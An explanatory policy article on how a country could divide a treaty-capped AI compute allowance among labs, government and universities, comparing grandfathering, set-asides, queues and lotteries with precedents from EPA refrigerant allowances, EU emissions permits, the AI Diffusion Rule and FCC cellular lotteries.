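# Dividing a national compute allowance among domestic firms, government and research users

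## What a national compute allowance is

A national compute allowance is the total computing power that an international treaty would let one country hold or use in a given period. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted proposals that would slow the development of the most advanced AI by limiting computing power. A government that signed such a treaty would have to decide how to divide its allowance among companies, agencies and universities.

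Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training builds or improves a model by adjusting its internal numbers through a vast number of calculations. Inference is running the finished model for users, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Both use the same kinds of specialised chip. These chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A chip that calculates three times as fast counts as three. Dean (2025) notes in *Compute Forecast* that processing speed is most directly relevant to training but is also a good proxy for inference.

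### Why treaties would limit chips

Treaty drafters would rather limit an AI system's abilities than its compute. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), they have to use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

Chips are also easier to monitor than algorithms, which a researcher can memorise and take elsewhere. They are expensive, frontier training takes thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Large data centres can be detected by their size and electricity use.

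Improvements in algorithms weaken any compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed allowance would do after two years what would have taken nine times as much compute at the start. Their draft therefore restricts AI research as well. When a government divides an allowance, the same trend can make a share more powerful, and more worth fighting over, even if the number of chips in it stays the same.

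### What the main proposals would cap

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, dated November 2025, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks). The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Any linked group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

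These rules limit the size of a single run and where chips may be kept, but the draft's articles on training and chips set no total for a country. A country with many chips could therefore do far more training than one with few. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s working at a realistic pace would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same pace, 800,000 H100s would take about 21 minutes, and could complete some 25,000 runs of that size in a year if the inspectors approved them all. The nearest thing to an overall cap is a clause that lets the treaty's council limit total annual production of AI chips, but it has no rule for deciding which buyers would get the new chips. The commentary is clearer about ownership, and would let large data centres stay in private hands under monitoring.

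The other main proposal, from July 2026, comes closer to a true national allowance. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, usually called by its subtitle, Plan A, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the authors' odds of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

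The Plan A scenario sets numbers for whole countries, including a United States cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The scenario gives the permitted growth as fourfold a year, while 80,000 Hours gives it as one doubling a year. A supplement quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* may explain the difference, because in it the stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and at most doubles annually after that. Forethought also reports a 2040 split of 35 percent for the United States, 20 percent for China and 45 percent for everyone else.

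Plan A is much less detailed about allocation within each country. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, chips would go only to licensed customers, and existing companies would continue to train the models. Each government would regulate its own firms, and a sale of permits would pay for a dividend to citizens. These rules don't settle how many units a given lab, ministry or university would get, or who would have the authority to decide. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats the United States as a single actor, when private companies own the labs and data centres, and Congress, the courts, federal agencies and the states share the power to act. A dispute over shares would involve all of those bodies.

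Plan A's allowance grows each year, so a government could give newcomers part of the increase without taking compute from existing users. If a treaty set the allowance below what a country already had, the government would have to take compute away from some of them.

### Choices that come before any division

The treaty or the government has to define a share before allocating any. A share could be measured as a stock, the number of chips installed at a given moment, or as a flow, the number of operations those chips perform in a year. Stocks are easier to inspect. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, each country would keep a register of the chip types, quantities and serial numbers in its large clusters, and update it at least every 90 days. Measuring a flow requires a trustworthy meter on every cluster and agreement on how to count operations at different levels of numerical precision.

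The choice of measure would also affect how holders use their chips. Under a limit on stock, labs would run their chips day and night, because leaving them idle would waste part of the allowance. They would also look for hardware that performs better than its official rating, which is possible because the H100-equivalent measures operations per second but not memory. A yearly limit on operations would instead encourage labs to save operations. Unless the rules forbade it, a lab could leave its chips idle for months and then use the whole year's operations on one very large training run, which may be what the treaty was meant to prevent.

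An allowance can set a single total for all compute or separate totals for training and inference. Under a single total, each lab decides how much compute goes to new models and how much to customers, and can change the split overnight. Separate totals would let a treaty limit training strictly and inference loosely. Kokotajlo's group has floated a rule of this sort, with 80 percent of a lab's compute going to customers. Inspectors would need a way to tell training from inference. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than inference does, so slow cabling can confine a cluster to inference. The drawback is that nobody could quickly turn such a cluster back to permitted training.

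Who holds the shares may affect the distribution of compute more than any formula for dividing them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If shares went to the owners of chips, Anthropic would hold few shares and would depend on its competitors Google and xAI being willing to rent to it. If shares went to developers, owners could run the chips they rent out only for tenants with a share.

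Cloud providers are a middle option, with the advantage that there are few of them and they already track what customers use. But they would become gatekeepers, and some of them build frontier models themselves. The developer rule also leaves some compute hard to assign. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which Epoch AI estimates could add around 25 percent to OpenAI's compute, even though OpenAI does not control those chips. A regulator would have to assign the chips to one company and make sure it did not count them twice.

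Data centre builders want their shares of the allowance fixed for years, but AI chips last only a few years and the industry changes even faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, so a share fixed at the first figure would have covered 6 percent of the second. Shorter terms let a government correct its mistakes, but each renewal starts a new fight over the shares. If shares are percentages, they grow automatically when the cap rises, whereas if they are fixed numbers of units, the government can give the increase to someone else.

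### An example: 800,000 units for a country that has a million

Suppose a country has three frontier labs, companies that train models at or near the most capable level. A fourth company, D, wants to join them and has no compute. The holdings when the treaty takes effect are these:

| User | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Lab A | 500,000 |
| Lab B | 300,000 |
| Lab C | 100,000 |
| Government | 60,000 |
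| Universities | 40,000 |
| Newcomer D | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** |

The treaty allows the country 800,000 installed chips, a single total that covers both training and inference. It leaves the government to divide that total among the organizations that use the chips, regardless of who owns them.

The figures are invented and small by current standards. OpenAI alone had about twice the country's allowance at the end of 2025. The public holdings are more generous than they look. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) puts the European Union's planned AI Factories, which serve researchers, start-ups and smaller firms, at up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each. The universities in this example have more compute than that, and they don't share it with firms.

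Labs A and B could use the entire allowance with the chips they already have, so any share given to C, the government, the universities or D would reduce what A and B now run. The 200,000 surplus units would still exist. Under rules like those Scher and colleagues propose, a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so a lab that lost part of its share would have to dispose of the extra chips under supervision.

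### Scarcity rent

A cap makes permission to use a chip valuable in itself. Suppose that owning and running one H100-equivalent costs $10,000 a year, and that the country's users would pay $16,000 a year for each one if only 800,000 were in use. The $6,000 difference is scarcity rent, the extra value that a share has only because the total is capped. Across the whole allowance, this rent comes to $4.8 billion a year.

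The method of dividing the allowance determines who receives the $4.8 billion in rent. If the government gives shares away, the recipients keep the rent. If it auctions them, most of the rent goes to the treasury. In a lottery, the winners receive it. In a queue, it goes to whoever reaches the front, minus what they spent getting there. When officials choose who gets shares, they are also choosing who gets the money. Giving shares away does not keep prices low for customers, because a lab that paid nothing for its share can still charge the market price.

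A lab that could win 10,000 more units by persuasion would gain $60 million a year in rent, so it could profitably spend anything less than that on lobbyists, lawyers and well-connected hires. Economists call this rent-seeking, because the spending captures rent without producing more compute. Separately from the rent, the treaty causes the loss of whatever the 200,000 lost units would have produced. No method of division can recover that loss, but a poor one can increase it by cutting off the most useful work.

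Compute can become scarce without any treaty. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30 percent that year as demand grew faster than supply. High prices normally bring more chips into use, but they could not do so under a binding cap.

### Five tests for a method of division

A good allocation method puts compute where it brings the most benefit. Willingness to pay is one measure of this, but a poor one for university research or public safety work, where most of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it.

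*Openness to newcomers* is whether D can get in and C can grow. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) observe in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that the cost of compute has already marginalised academics and smaller companies. A cap would make D's position worse, because D would need a share of the allowance as well as the money to buy chips.

*Resistance to lobbying* depends on how much an applicant can gain by persuading someone. A fixed formula leaves little to lobby over once it is law, although lobbying over the formula itself may be intense. The industry has won such arguments before. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips.

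*Ease of checking.* Foreign inspectors care about the national total, but the government also has to know that each holder is within its share. Chips should be fairly easy to locate, since about 99 percent of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, according to 80,000 Hours. It is harder to check what the chips are doing or who is really behind a rental contract, so an allocation method that depends on either needs far more inspection than one that depends on a count of chips.

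Officials who can grant or withhold compute can decide which companies build advanced AI, and can favour friends or punish critics. Published criteria, written reasons for decisions and a right of appeal restrain that power. These safeguards do less for a lab whose share expires next year, because it has reason to please officials even if they ask for nothing.

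## Free shares based on past use

Grandfathering means giving out shares free, in proportion to what each user held or used before the cap. Governments often start this way when they limit something companies already depend on, because every company can keep operating and nobody has to pay for permission. According to Bornstein and Bedi, several of the largest emissions trading systems give out permits free, mainly because governments fear that companies would otherwise move abroad.

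### Calculating the shares

The government first picks a baseline period and records how much compute each user had in it. It then works out each user's fraction of the national total and multiplies that fraction by the allowance:

share = allowance × (user's baseline ÷ everyone's baseline)

In the example country, users held 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and the treaty allows 800,000, so each user keeps 80 percent of what it had. Bornstein and Bedi write the same rule as *A* = γ × *H*, where *H* is a company's past use and γ is a scaling factor between 0 and 1, here 0.8.

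Most governments would not stop there, because plain grandfathering cuts the army and the universities as deeply as the labs and gives Newcomer D nothing. Suppose the government first reserves 80,000 units for defence and other government work, 40,000 for research and 20,000 for newcomers. Those set-asides leave a general pool of 660,000 for the three labs, which divide it in proportion to their old holdings:

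| User | Before the treaty | Grandfathering alone | With set-asides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 500,000 | 400,000 | 366,667 |
| Lab B | 300,000 | 240,000 | 220,000 |
| Lab C | 100,000 | 80,000 | 73,333 |
| Government | 60,000 | 48,000 | 80,000 |
| Universities | 40,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| Newcomer D | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **800,000** | **800,000** |

The labs now keep about 73 percent of their old compute instead of 80 percent. At the example's scarcity rent of $6,000 a unit, the set-asides take $360 million a year from them. Lab A still receives $2.2 billion a year in rent without paying for it, because it was the largest user when the cap took effect.

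These figures assume that the government and the universities give up their claims on the general pool once they have their set-asides. If the rules let them keep both, the government would have 119,600 units, twice what it had before the treaty, and Lab A would fall to 330,000. A drafter could easily leave it unclear whether they may keep both.

### Choosing the baseline

If the baseline year is in the future, companies have a reason to build early. Suppose the government announces that next year's holdings will fix the shares, and Lab C responds by adding 10,000 chips. If nobody else does the same, C's share rises from 80,000 to about 87,100 units, and the extra units bring in some $43 million a year in rent for as long as the shares last. Running 10,000 chips through the baseline year costs $100 million at the example's prices, but C can recover much of that by renting them to customers.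 The same purchase would bring Lab A only about 4,000 more units, because A already has half the total and the units it gets for the new chips would come largely out of its existing share.

If every user expands by 10 percent, each user's share stays the same, but the country has 300,000 surplus chips to dispose of instead of 200,000. The extra 100,000 would have cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. Labs could also use those chips for frontier training until the cap takes effect, so the announcement would speed up the work the treaty was meant to slow.

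The obvious remedy is to base shares on use in years that have already ended. This works well in a stable industry but badly in AI, where OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in two years. An old baseline moves shares from labs that grew quickly to labs that grew slowly. It also depends on records that companies may never have kept, particularly for rented chips, whose past use both the cloud provider and the tenant could claim.

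The government also has to decide whether to update the baseline. If it never does, a lab that has stopped doing useful work keeps its share. If it recalculates every few years, each lab has a reason to keep all its chips busy, even on work of little value. Each lab also has a reason not to lend spare capacity to a rival, because that use might count toward the rival's baseline.

### How the United States divides refrigerants

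The closest working precedent is the American system for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant chemicals that warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 international agreement, limits HFCs country by country. Congress set the American limits in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of December 2020 and assigned the programme to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

EPA counts HFCs in units weighted by each chemical's warming effect, much as H100-equivalents weight chips by speed. A company that makes HFCs in the United States must use one production allowance and one consumption allowance for each unit. An importer uses only a consumption allowance. Both kinds expire at the end of the year. The national caps were 90 percent of the historical baseline in 2022 and 2023 and are 60 percent from 2024 to 2028. They drop to 30 percent in 2029 and reach 15 percent in 2036.

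EPA chose grandfathering with little time to consider alternatives. An official told ACHR News, a heating and cooling trade publication, that Congress had given the agency 273 days to design the system. EPA gave each company a share of the general pool in proportion to its three highest years between 2011 and 2019. Every baseline year was over before the law passed, so no company could increase its share by importing more.

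The official also promised that EPA would rethink the approach for the next rule. That rule, which covers 2024 to 2028, required companies to have been active in 2021 or 2022 to qualify, but kept the same years for calculating the size of their shares. EPA's *HFC Allowances* shows that the agency used those years again in October 2026, when it issued allowances for 2027. A company's imports in 2011 can therefore still affect its share sixteen years later.

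The caps for 2026 are 229,521,263 production allowances and 181,522,990 consumption allowances. The notice announcing them, EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons*, gives this division of the production allowances:

| Recipient | Production allowances, 2026 | Percent of cap |
|---|---|---|
| Solstice (formerly Honeywell) | 110,772,893 | 48.3 |
| Chemours | 48,932,709 | 21.3 |
| Mexichem Fluor | 32,640,740 | 14.2 |
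| Arkema | 26,394,276 | 11.5 |
| Iofina Chemical (including 3,000 for export) | 4,135 | under 0.1 |
| Priority uses | 9,776,509 | 4.3 |
| Inhaler set-aside | 1,000,000 | 0.4 |

Solstice's 48 percent overstates its advantage. A producer needs a consumption allowance for every unit it makes, and consumption allowances are scarcer, so they usually limit production. Solstice used only 45 percent of its production allowances in 2025, according to preliminary figures in EPA's draft report *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026). Its share of the consumption cap, about 28 percent, is a better guide to its position.

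That fraction has hardly changed. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, which lists the first allocation, shows the same company with 30 percent of consumption allowances in 2022. Six companies, including Solstice, hold about 80 percent of the general consumption pool in 2026, and 68 others share the rest. The 68 include Walmart, with 1.4 million units, and an offshore drilling company, with 10.5 units.

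### Priority uses

Before it divides the general pool, EPA subtracts allowances for uses that Congress named in the law. These uses must have no safe or technically achievable substitute for HFCs and too few HFCs available from suppliers. EPA must review the list at least every five years. The first review, EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2025), dropped defence sprays and renewed the other five uses until 2030: inhalers, semiconductor manufacturing, fire suppression on aircraft, certain foams for boats and trailers, and mission-critical military equipment.

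Priority users receive what EPA calculates they need, so the general cut does not apply to them. The Defense Department received 2.3 million units in 2022 and 6.16 million in 2026. The consumption cap fell by a third over that period, so the department's share of it rose from 0.8 percent to 3.4 percent. All priority uses take 5.4 percent of the 2026 cap. If they still needed the same amount in 2036, they would take more than 20 percent, and the general pool would shrink much faster than the cap. Under a compute treaty that tightened over time, labs' allowances would likewise shrink faster than the national allowance if defence received its share first.

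EPA also kept back one million units of each kind in 2026 for inhaler makers, in case a pandemic or another health emergency raised demand. Nobody applied by the April 30 deadline. EPA (2026) announced in May that it had returned the units to the general pool in proportion to existing allocations. Solstice got about 30 percent of the consumption allowances and half of the production allowances. Recipients had only seven months left to use them, but EPA has reserved the same amount for 2027. The delay is a small drawback compared with the protection the reserve offers in an emergency, and the automatic return keeps the delay short. A compute reserve without such a rule could go unused all year.

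### What happened to the newcomers

A formula based on use dating back to 2011 gives nothing to a company that started in 2021. EPA therefore created a set-aside for the first year, limited to 200,000 units per newcomer. EPA (2022) reported approving 38 of 45 applications. Most successful applicants received the maximum.

EPA turned down the other seven for at least one of three reasons: they had sent incomplete applications, were not new to importing, or had corporate or family ties to a company that already had allowances. The last test matters a great deal for AI because, without it, a large lab could set up several nominal start-ups and collect a newcomer's share for each. One of the seven was Peter Williams, who did business as New Era Group. Four years after the refusal, he asked a federal appeals court to review the 2026 allocation (Williams, 2026, *Petition for Review*).

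The newcomers that received allowances have stayed small. In 2022 Honeywell had 412 times as many consumption allowances as a newcomer with the maximum share. By 2026 a newcomer's typical maximum share had shrunk to about 125,400 units, but Solstice's allocation had shrunk at the same rate, so the ratio was still 412. A company that wants to grow has to obtain allowances from others. First Continental International, a small importer with a history before the cap, did this and in 2025 imported seven times what its own allocation permitted.

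EPA barred the newcomers from transferring their allowances in 2022 and 2023, and some of those allowances went unused. Certified Refrigerant Services used none of its 200,000 units in 2022, and the car-parts chain Advance Auto Parts used none of its 190,699 in 2023. EPA lifted the ban in 2024, and Advance Auto Parts transferred its entire allocation that year and the next.

EPA's transfer data show that 16 companies transferred all of their 2025 consumption allowances, after rounding. Comparing their names with the 2022 list shows that 11 of them had entered through the newcomers' set-aside, more than a quarter of the 38 newcomers EPA admitted. A twelfth newcomer, Hungry Bear, transferred 99 percent.

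EPA says it is aware that some holders may transfer allowances purely for money and no longer import or distribute HFCs. These holders can't be identified from the transfer figures, because a company may also transfer its allowances to a partner that imports on its behalf. Not every newcomer sold its allowances. Cross World Group and Summit Refrigerants both imported more in 2025 than their own allocations covered, and several others used theirs in full. Solstice and Arkema, which are not newcomers, supplied about two-thirds of the allowances transferred that year.

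Still, the results are a warning for anyone designing a newcomers' set-aside for compute. In the example country, D could collect $120 million a year by passing its 20,000 units to Lab A, without training a model. The government could forbid this, as EPA did at first, but then it would need a way to recover the units of newcomers that fail. It could also let D keep its share only while D runs the chips itself, but then it would have to inspect what D does with them.

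EPA has not yet decided how to divide the programme's allowances from 2029. It suggests that companies may at first have been reluctant to transfer theirs partly because they did not know how a future formula would treat the transfer. A lab with idle chips would have the same worry if it thought that lending its share this year might reduce its share next year.

### Penalties paid in allowances

EPA can punish a company by withholding, retiring or revoking part of its allocation. It withholds allowances when a company has failed to file a report or an audit, and releases them once the company complies. If EPA retires allowances, they expire unused and national emissions fall. It gives revoked allowances to the company's competitors, except any it is penalising on the same day. In serious cases EPA can also ban a company from receiving or transferring allowances.

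For a first offence, EPA normally adds a 50 percent premium. For example, when Wilhelmsen Ships Service imported HFCs without using enough allowances, EPA retired 1,486.7 of the company's 2026 allowances and revoked another 743.4 as the premium.

EPA's *Administrative Consequences Under the HFC Allocation Rule* shows that the agency has used these powers on both large and small companies. It is revoking 4.6 million of Honeywell's allowances in stages from 2024 to 2028 because the company produced and imported HFCs without using enough allowances to cover them. The 2026 instalment is less than 2 percent of that year's allocation. EPA set a penalty of about 865,000 allowances for Bluon, a small company that began with 33,404 in 2022, and will keep taking the company's allowances until it has collected the full penalty.

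In the case most relevant to grandfathering, Altair Partners misreported the data that EPA used to calculate its share. EPA retired 2.4 million of the 2.9 million consumption allowances it had issued to Altair for 2022, and a similar number for 2023. When past use determines future shares, recipients can easily cheat by exaggerating their past use. A government dividing compute would need to check labs' historical records against chip purchases and electricity bills before issuing any allowances.

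EPA can apply penalties of this kind quickly. A company has 14 days to respond to a notice and cannot use the disputed allowances in the meantime. EPA also states that an allowance is not a property right, which makes it easier to take back. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a constitutional challenge to the programme, which left it in place (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

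Penalties that reduce next year's allowance would work less well for compute than for HFCs. If a company imports one ton of HFCs over its limit, EPA can offset the excess by retiring a ton from next year's supply. But a government cannot undo an illegal training run by taking chips away afterwards, since the lab already has the model. A lab that expected one forbidden run to put it far ahead might accept the loss of next year's share.

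### The EU's national allocation plans

The European Union's emissions trading system shows what can go wrong when governments are generous with free permits. From 2005 to 2012, each member state decided in a national allocation plan how many carbon dioxide permits its industries would get and how to divide them among power stations and factories, though the European Commission could demand changes. EU law required governments to give away at least 95 percent of the permits in the first period, 2005 to 2007, and at least 90 percent in the second.

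Governments had poor data on past emissions, relied heavily on figures from the companies themselves and did not want to disadvantage their own industries. In *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, Ellerman and Buchner (2008) compared permits with verified emissions in 2005 and 2006 and found that emissions were about 3 percent below the number of permits. Some of the gap came from real cuts in emissions, but they estimated that over-allocation may have been as large as 125 million permits. When the first verified figures came out in the spring of 2006, the price of a permit fell by more than half within weeks, and by the end of 2007 it was close to zero.

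A compute treaty that fixed each country's total would prevent this failure, because a government that gave one lab too much would have to give another too little. The risk would return if countries could propose their own totals or decide which chips count toward them.

The other problem was windfall profit, which a fixed total would not prevent. A power company that burned coal used up permits it could otherwise have sold, so it added their market value to the price of electricity even though it had received them free. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector*, estimated that German and Dutch power companies passed on between 60 and 100 percent of that value. In 2008, the consultancy Point Carbon forecast that power companies in five countries would gain between €23 billion and €71 billion over the second period. From 2013 the EU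 made most power companies buy their permits.

AI labs with free shares could likewise charge the full market price. Foreign competition could hold that price down, but less so if the treaty also limited compute in the other leading countries.

### A formula for AI inference

Bornstein and Bedi propose a different kind of free allocation for AI, called benchmarking. It rewards efficiency, which grandfathering does not: a company that wasted power in the baseline years gets a larger share for having done so. Their formula is:

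allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations a company performs for inference. The benchmark is the power an operation should need, and the allowances are units of power the company may use over the year. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it to reward clean energy or lower it to punish past violations or monopolistic behaviour.

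Suppose two companies each perform 1,000 units of operations, and the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of operations. Both get 1,000 units of power. The first needs only 0.8 per unit of operations, so it uses 800 and can sell 200. The second needs 1.25, so it must buy 250, improve its hardware and software, or cut its operations to 800 units.

The proposal covers only inference. Bornstein and Bedi fear that capping all AI computation would harm research, and they want to save energy and help smaller companies, not slow the development of dangerous systems. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted has roughly the opposite priorities and focuses mainly on training.

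The formula also sets no national total. Allowances rise with the output companies report, so if every company doubled its inference, the regulator would issue twice as many. A government could fix this by scaling down all allowances to fit under the cap. But if all companies have the same benchmark, the benchmark then cancels out, and each company's share depends only on its output and assistance factor. With equal assistance factors, the result is grandfathering with a recent baseline. Efficient companies would still gain, because they could perform more operations with the same power.

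Bornstein and Bedi support their scheme with a simple model. A company that performs *x* operations suffers a loss of *x*^(−*k*) because its AI is imperfect, and this loss shrinks as *x* grows. The company also pays *a* for each operation. Without a cap, its best choice is *x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). If it can also buy or sell permission at a price *b* per operation, its best choice becomes *x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), which is always smaller. With *k* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.01, the company cuts its operations from 10 to about 7.

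The size of the free share does not appear in the second expression. In this model, a larger free share makes a company richer but does not change how much it computes, because every operation uses up permits that the company could have sold. The result assumes that permits have a positive price. The price of Europe's carbon permits had fallen to about zero by the end of 2007.

The model also covers only a single year. If next year's share depends on this year's output, each operation earns the company future allowances, so running more operations costs less than in the model. Bornstein and Bedi note that the EU currently uses a two-year rolling average of output. An AI lab could raise its average by answering more queries at a discount, or by having its own models generate text that nobody reads.

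## First-come queues and lotteries

Queues and lotteries do not depend on past use, so a newcomer can apply on the same terms as the largest lab. In a queue, the government approves eligible applications in order until the allowance is gone. In a lottery, it draws the winners at random. Officials do not have to decide whose work is most valuable under either method.

### What a queue rewards

A first-come queue fills every request while units remain, so the order of applications matters only if applicants expect the allowance to run out. Once they do, each has a reason to apply early and to ask for more than it may need. A lab that might need either 100,000 or 150,000 units next year will ask for 150,000, because it can't count on getting the other 50,000 later. Requests like this use up the allowance sooner, which gives everyone else more reason to apply early.

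The applicants at the front of a first-come queue tend to be those with full-time lawyers, a complete file on opening day and enough money to commit to a purchase before they know the result of their application. A university whose governing board has to approve large purchases would probably come later, however good its research.

The US government gave out its earliest radio licences first come, first served, according to *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office. From 1927 it relied mainly on hearings, in which rival applicants argued their cases before officials.

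### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest thing to a compute quota written so far is the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation that the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. The rule let eighteen close allies import advanced AI chips without limit and kept tight restrictions on China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It gave every other country the same basic allocation regardless of size, so India had the same limit as Iceland.

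That allocation was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that accounts for numerical precision. It equals about 50,000 H100s and was the total for 2025 through 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, would presume approval of each application until a country reached its limit. After that, it would apply what the regulation calls a "policy of denial" (AGORA, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). A country's limit could double if its government gave Washington security assurances.

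The country allocations were, in effect, a queue. The paragraph on them set no priorities among a country's hospitals, cloud companies and ministries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would add chips to a country's total when it licensed them, so an applicant's place depended on how fast officials processed its application as well as on when it arrived. An official could have favoured one company by reading its application first. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) promised a public dashboard with each country's running total, which would have helped applicants plan but also let them see when to rush.

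Many buyers would never have joined the queue, because one exemption covered orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips per buyer each year. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The rule applied the limit to the ultimate parent company to stop companies from splitting large orders among their subsidiaries.

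These small orders did not count toward the country's limit, so thirty buyers using the full exemption could have imported more chips in one year than the national allocation allowed in three. That may be acceptable in an export rule, but under a treaty with a fixed total, every chip would have to count. In the example country, 100 organisations with 1,700 units each would take 170,000 units, about a fifth of the allowance.

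Data-centre operators that passed a security review also had allocations of their own:

| Route | Approximate limit in advanced chips | Counted toward the country's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 per buyer per year | No |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 per country, 2025 to 2027 | Yes |
| Operators vetted for one country | 40,000 each in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No |
| Operators from allied countries vetted worldwide | 7 percent of the operator's total computing power in any one country | No |

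A single vetted operator could therefore have received more than six times the ordinary allocation of the country it worked in. To qualify, an operator could have no ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of embargoed countries. An accredited outside assessor had to certify every year that its data centres met standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for commercial cloud services. The operator also needed safeguards against tampering and chip seizure, and had to report its chip inventory twice a year. Operators vetted for a single country also had to report their customers.

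Chip companies, AI executives and European officials objected to the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the licensing requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally rescinded the rule that November, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule is therefore evidence of how a government would design a compute quota, but nobody knows whether buyers would have rushed to apply or whether the security reviews would have kept up with demand.

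### The cellular licence lotteries

The results of past lotteries are on record. In the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divided the radio frequencies for mobile phones into two licences in each local market. One was for a traditional telephone company and usually had a single serious applicant. The other was open to outsiders, and many wanted it.

The FCC first awarded cellular licenses through hearings, which could cost an applicant several hundred thousand dollars and often took more than a year. Some were decided by tiny differences in promised coverage. In May 1984 the FCC switched to lotteries for all but the 30 largest markets. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the change in 1987 because the FCC had so many applications to process.

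The lotteries made that problem worse. Gregson reports in *Cellular licenses* that the FCC received more than 550 applications for the markets ranked 61 to 90 by size. It received more than 5,100 for the next 30 markets, the first for which applicants knew from the start that there would be a lottery. Applications per market rose from about 18 to 170, even though the markets were smaller. The last round of metropolitan markets, in 1986, attracted more than 37,000 applications. The FCC could not set the dates of one round until it had found somewhere to store the paperwork, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The FCC voted to speed up cellular licensing* (1985).

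Most of the new applicants needed no knowledge of telephones. Firms known as application mills copied one completed application for thousands of clients. Applicants also formed coalitions in which the winner kept a majority of the licence and the other members, sometimes hundreds of them, got small stakes. The winners included a plumber, an accountant and a welder who had no intention of building a network. They sold their licences to companies that planned to build one, and Bazelon and colleagues put the windfalls in the tens of millions of dollars. In 1985 the FCC's chairman complained to a senator that many applicants treated the lottery as a "sweepstakes".

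Lotteries took an average of 412 days from application to award, compared with 720 for hearings, according to the FCC figures in RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*. Drawing a name was quick, but the FCC still had to process the applications and check the winner. In its later lotteries for areas without service, rivals could file objections to the winner, and if the FCC did not grant the licence, it held another draw.

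The 412-day figure also excludes the time that real operators then spent buying licences from the winners. Bazelon and colleagues point out that a lottery depends entirely on resale to get licences to the companies that can use them best. Some serious operators gave up because they could not plan a business around a draw. In 1993, Congress let the FCC replace lotteries with auctions.

Slow resale would do more damage with compute than with cellular licences. A cellular licence kept its value for many years, so a year of bargaining wasted only a small part of its life. A one-year compute share could expire before the winner and the buyer agreed on a price.

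### Both methods in the example country

Suppose the example country opens a queue for its 800,000 units. Each existing user asks for the compute it already has, and Newcomer D asks for 20,000 units. The requests exceed the allowance by 220,000, and the outcome depends on who applies first:

| User | Request | Labs A and B first | Smallest requests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 500,000 | 500,000 | 280,000 |
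| Lab B | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Lab C | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Government | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Universities | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Newcomer D | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
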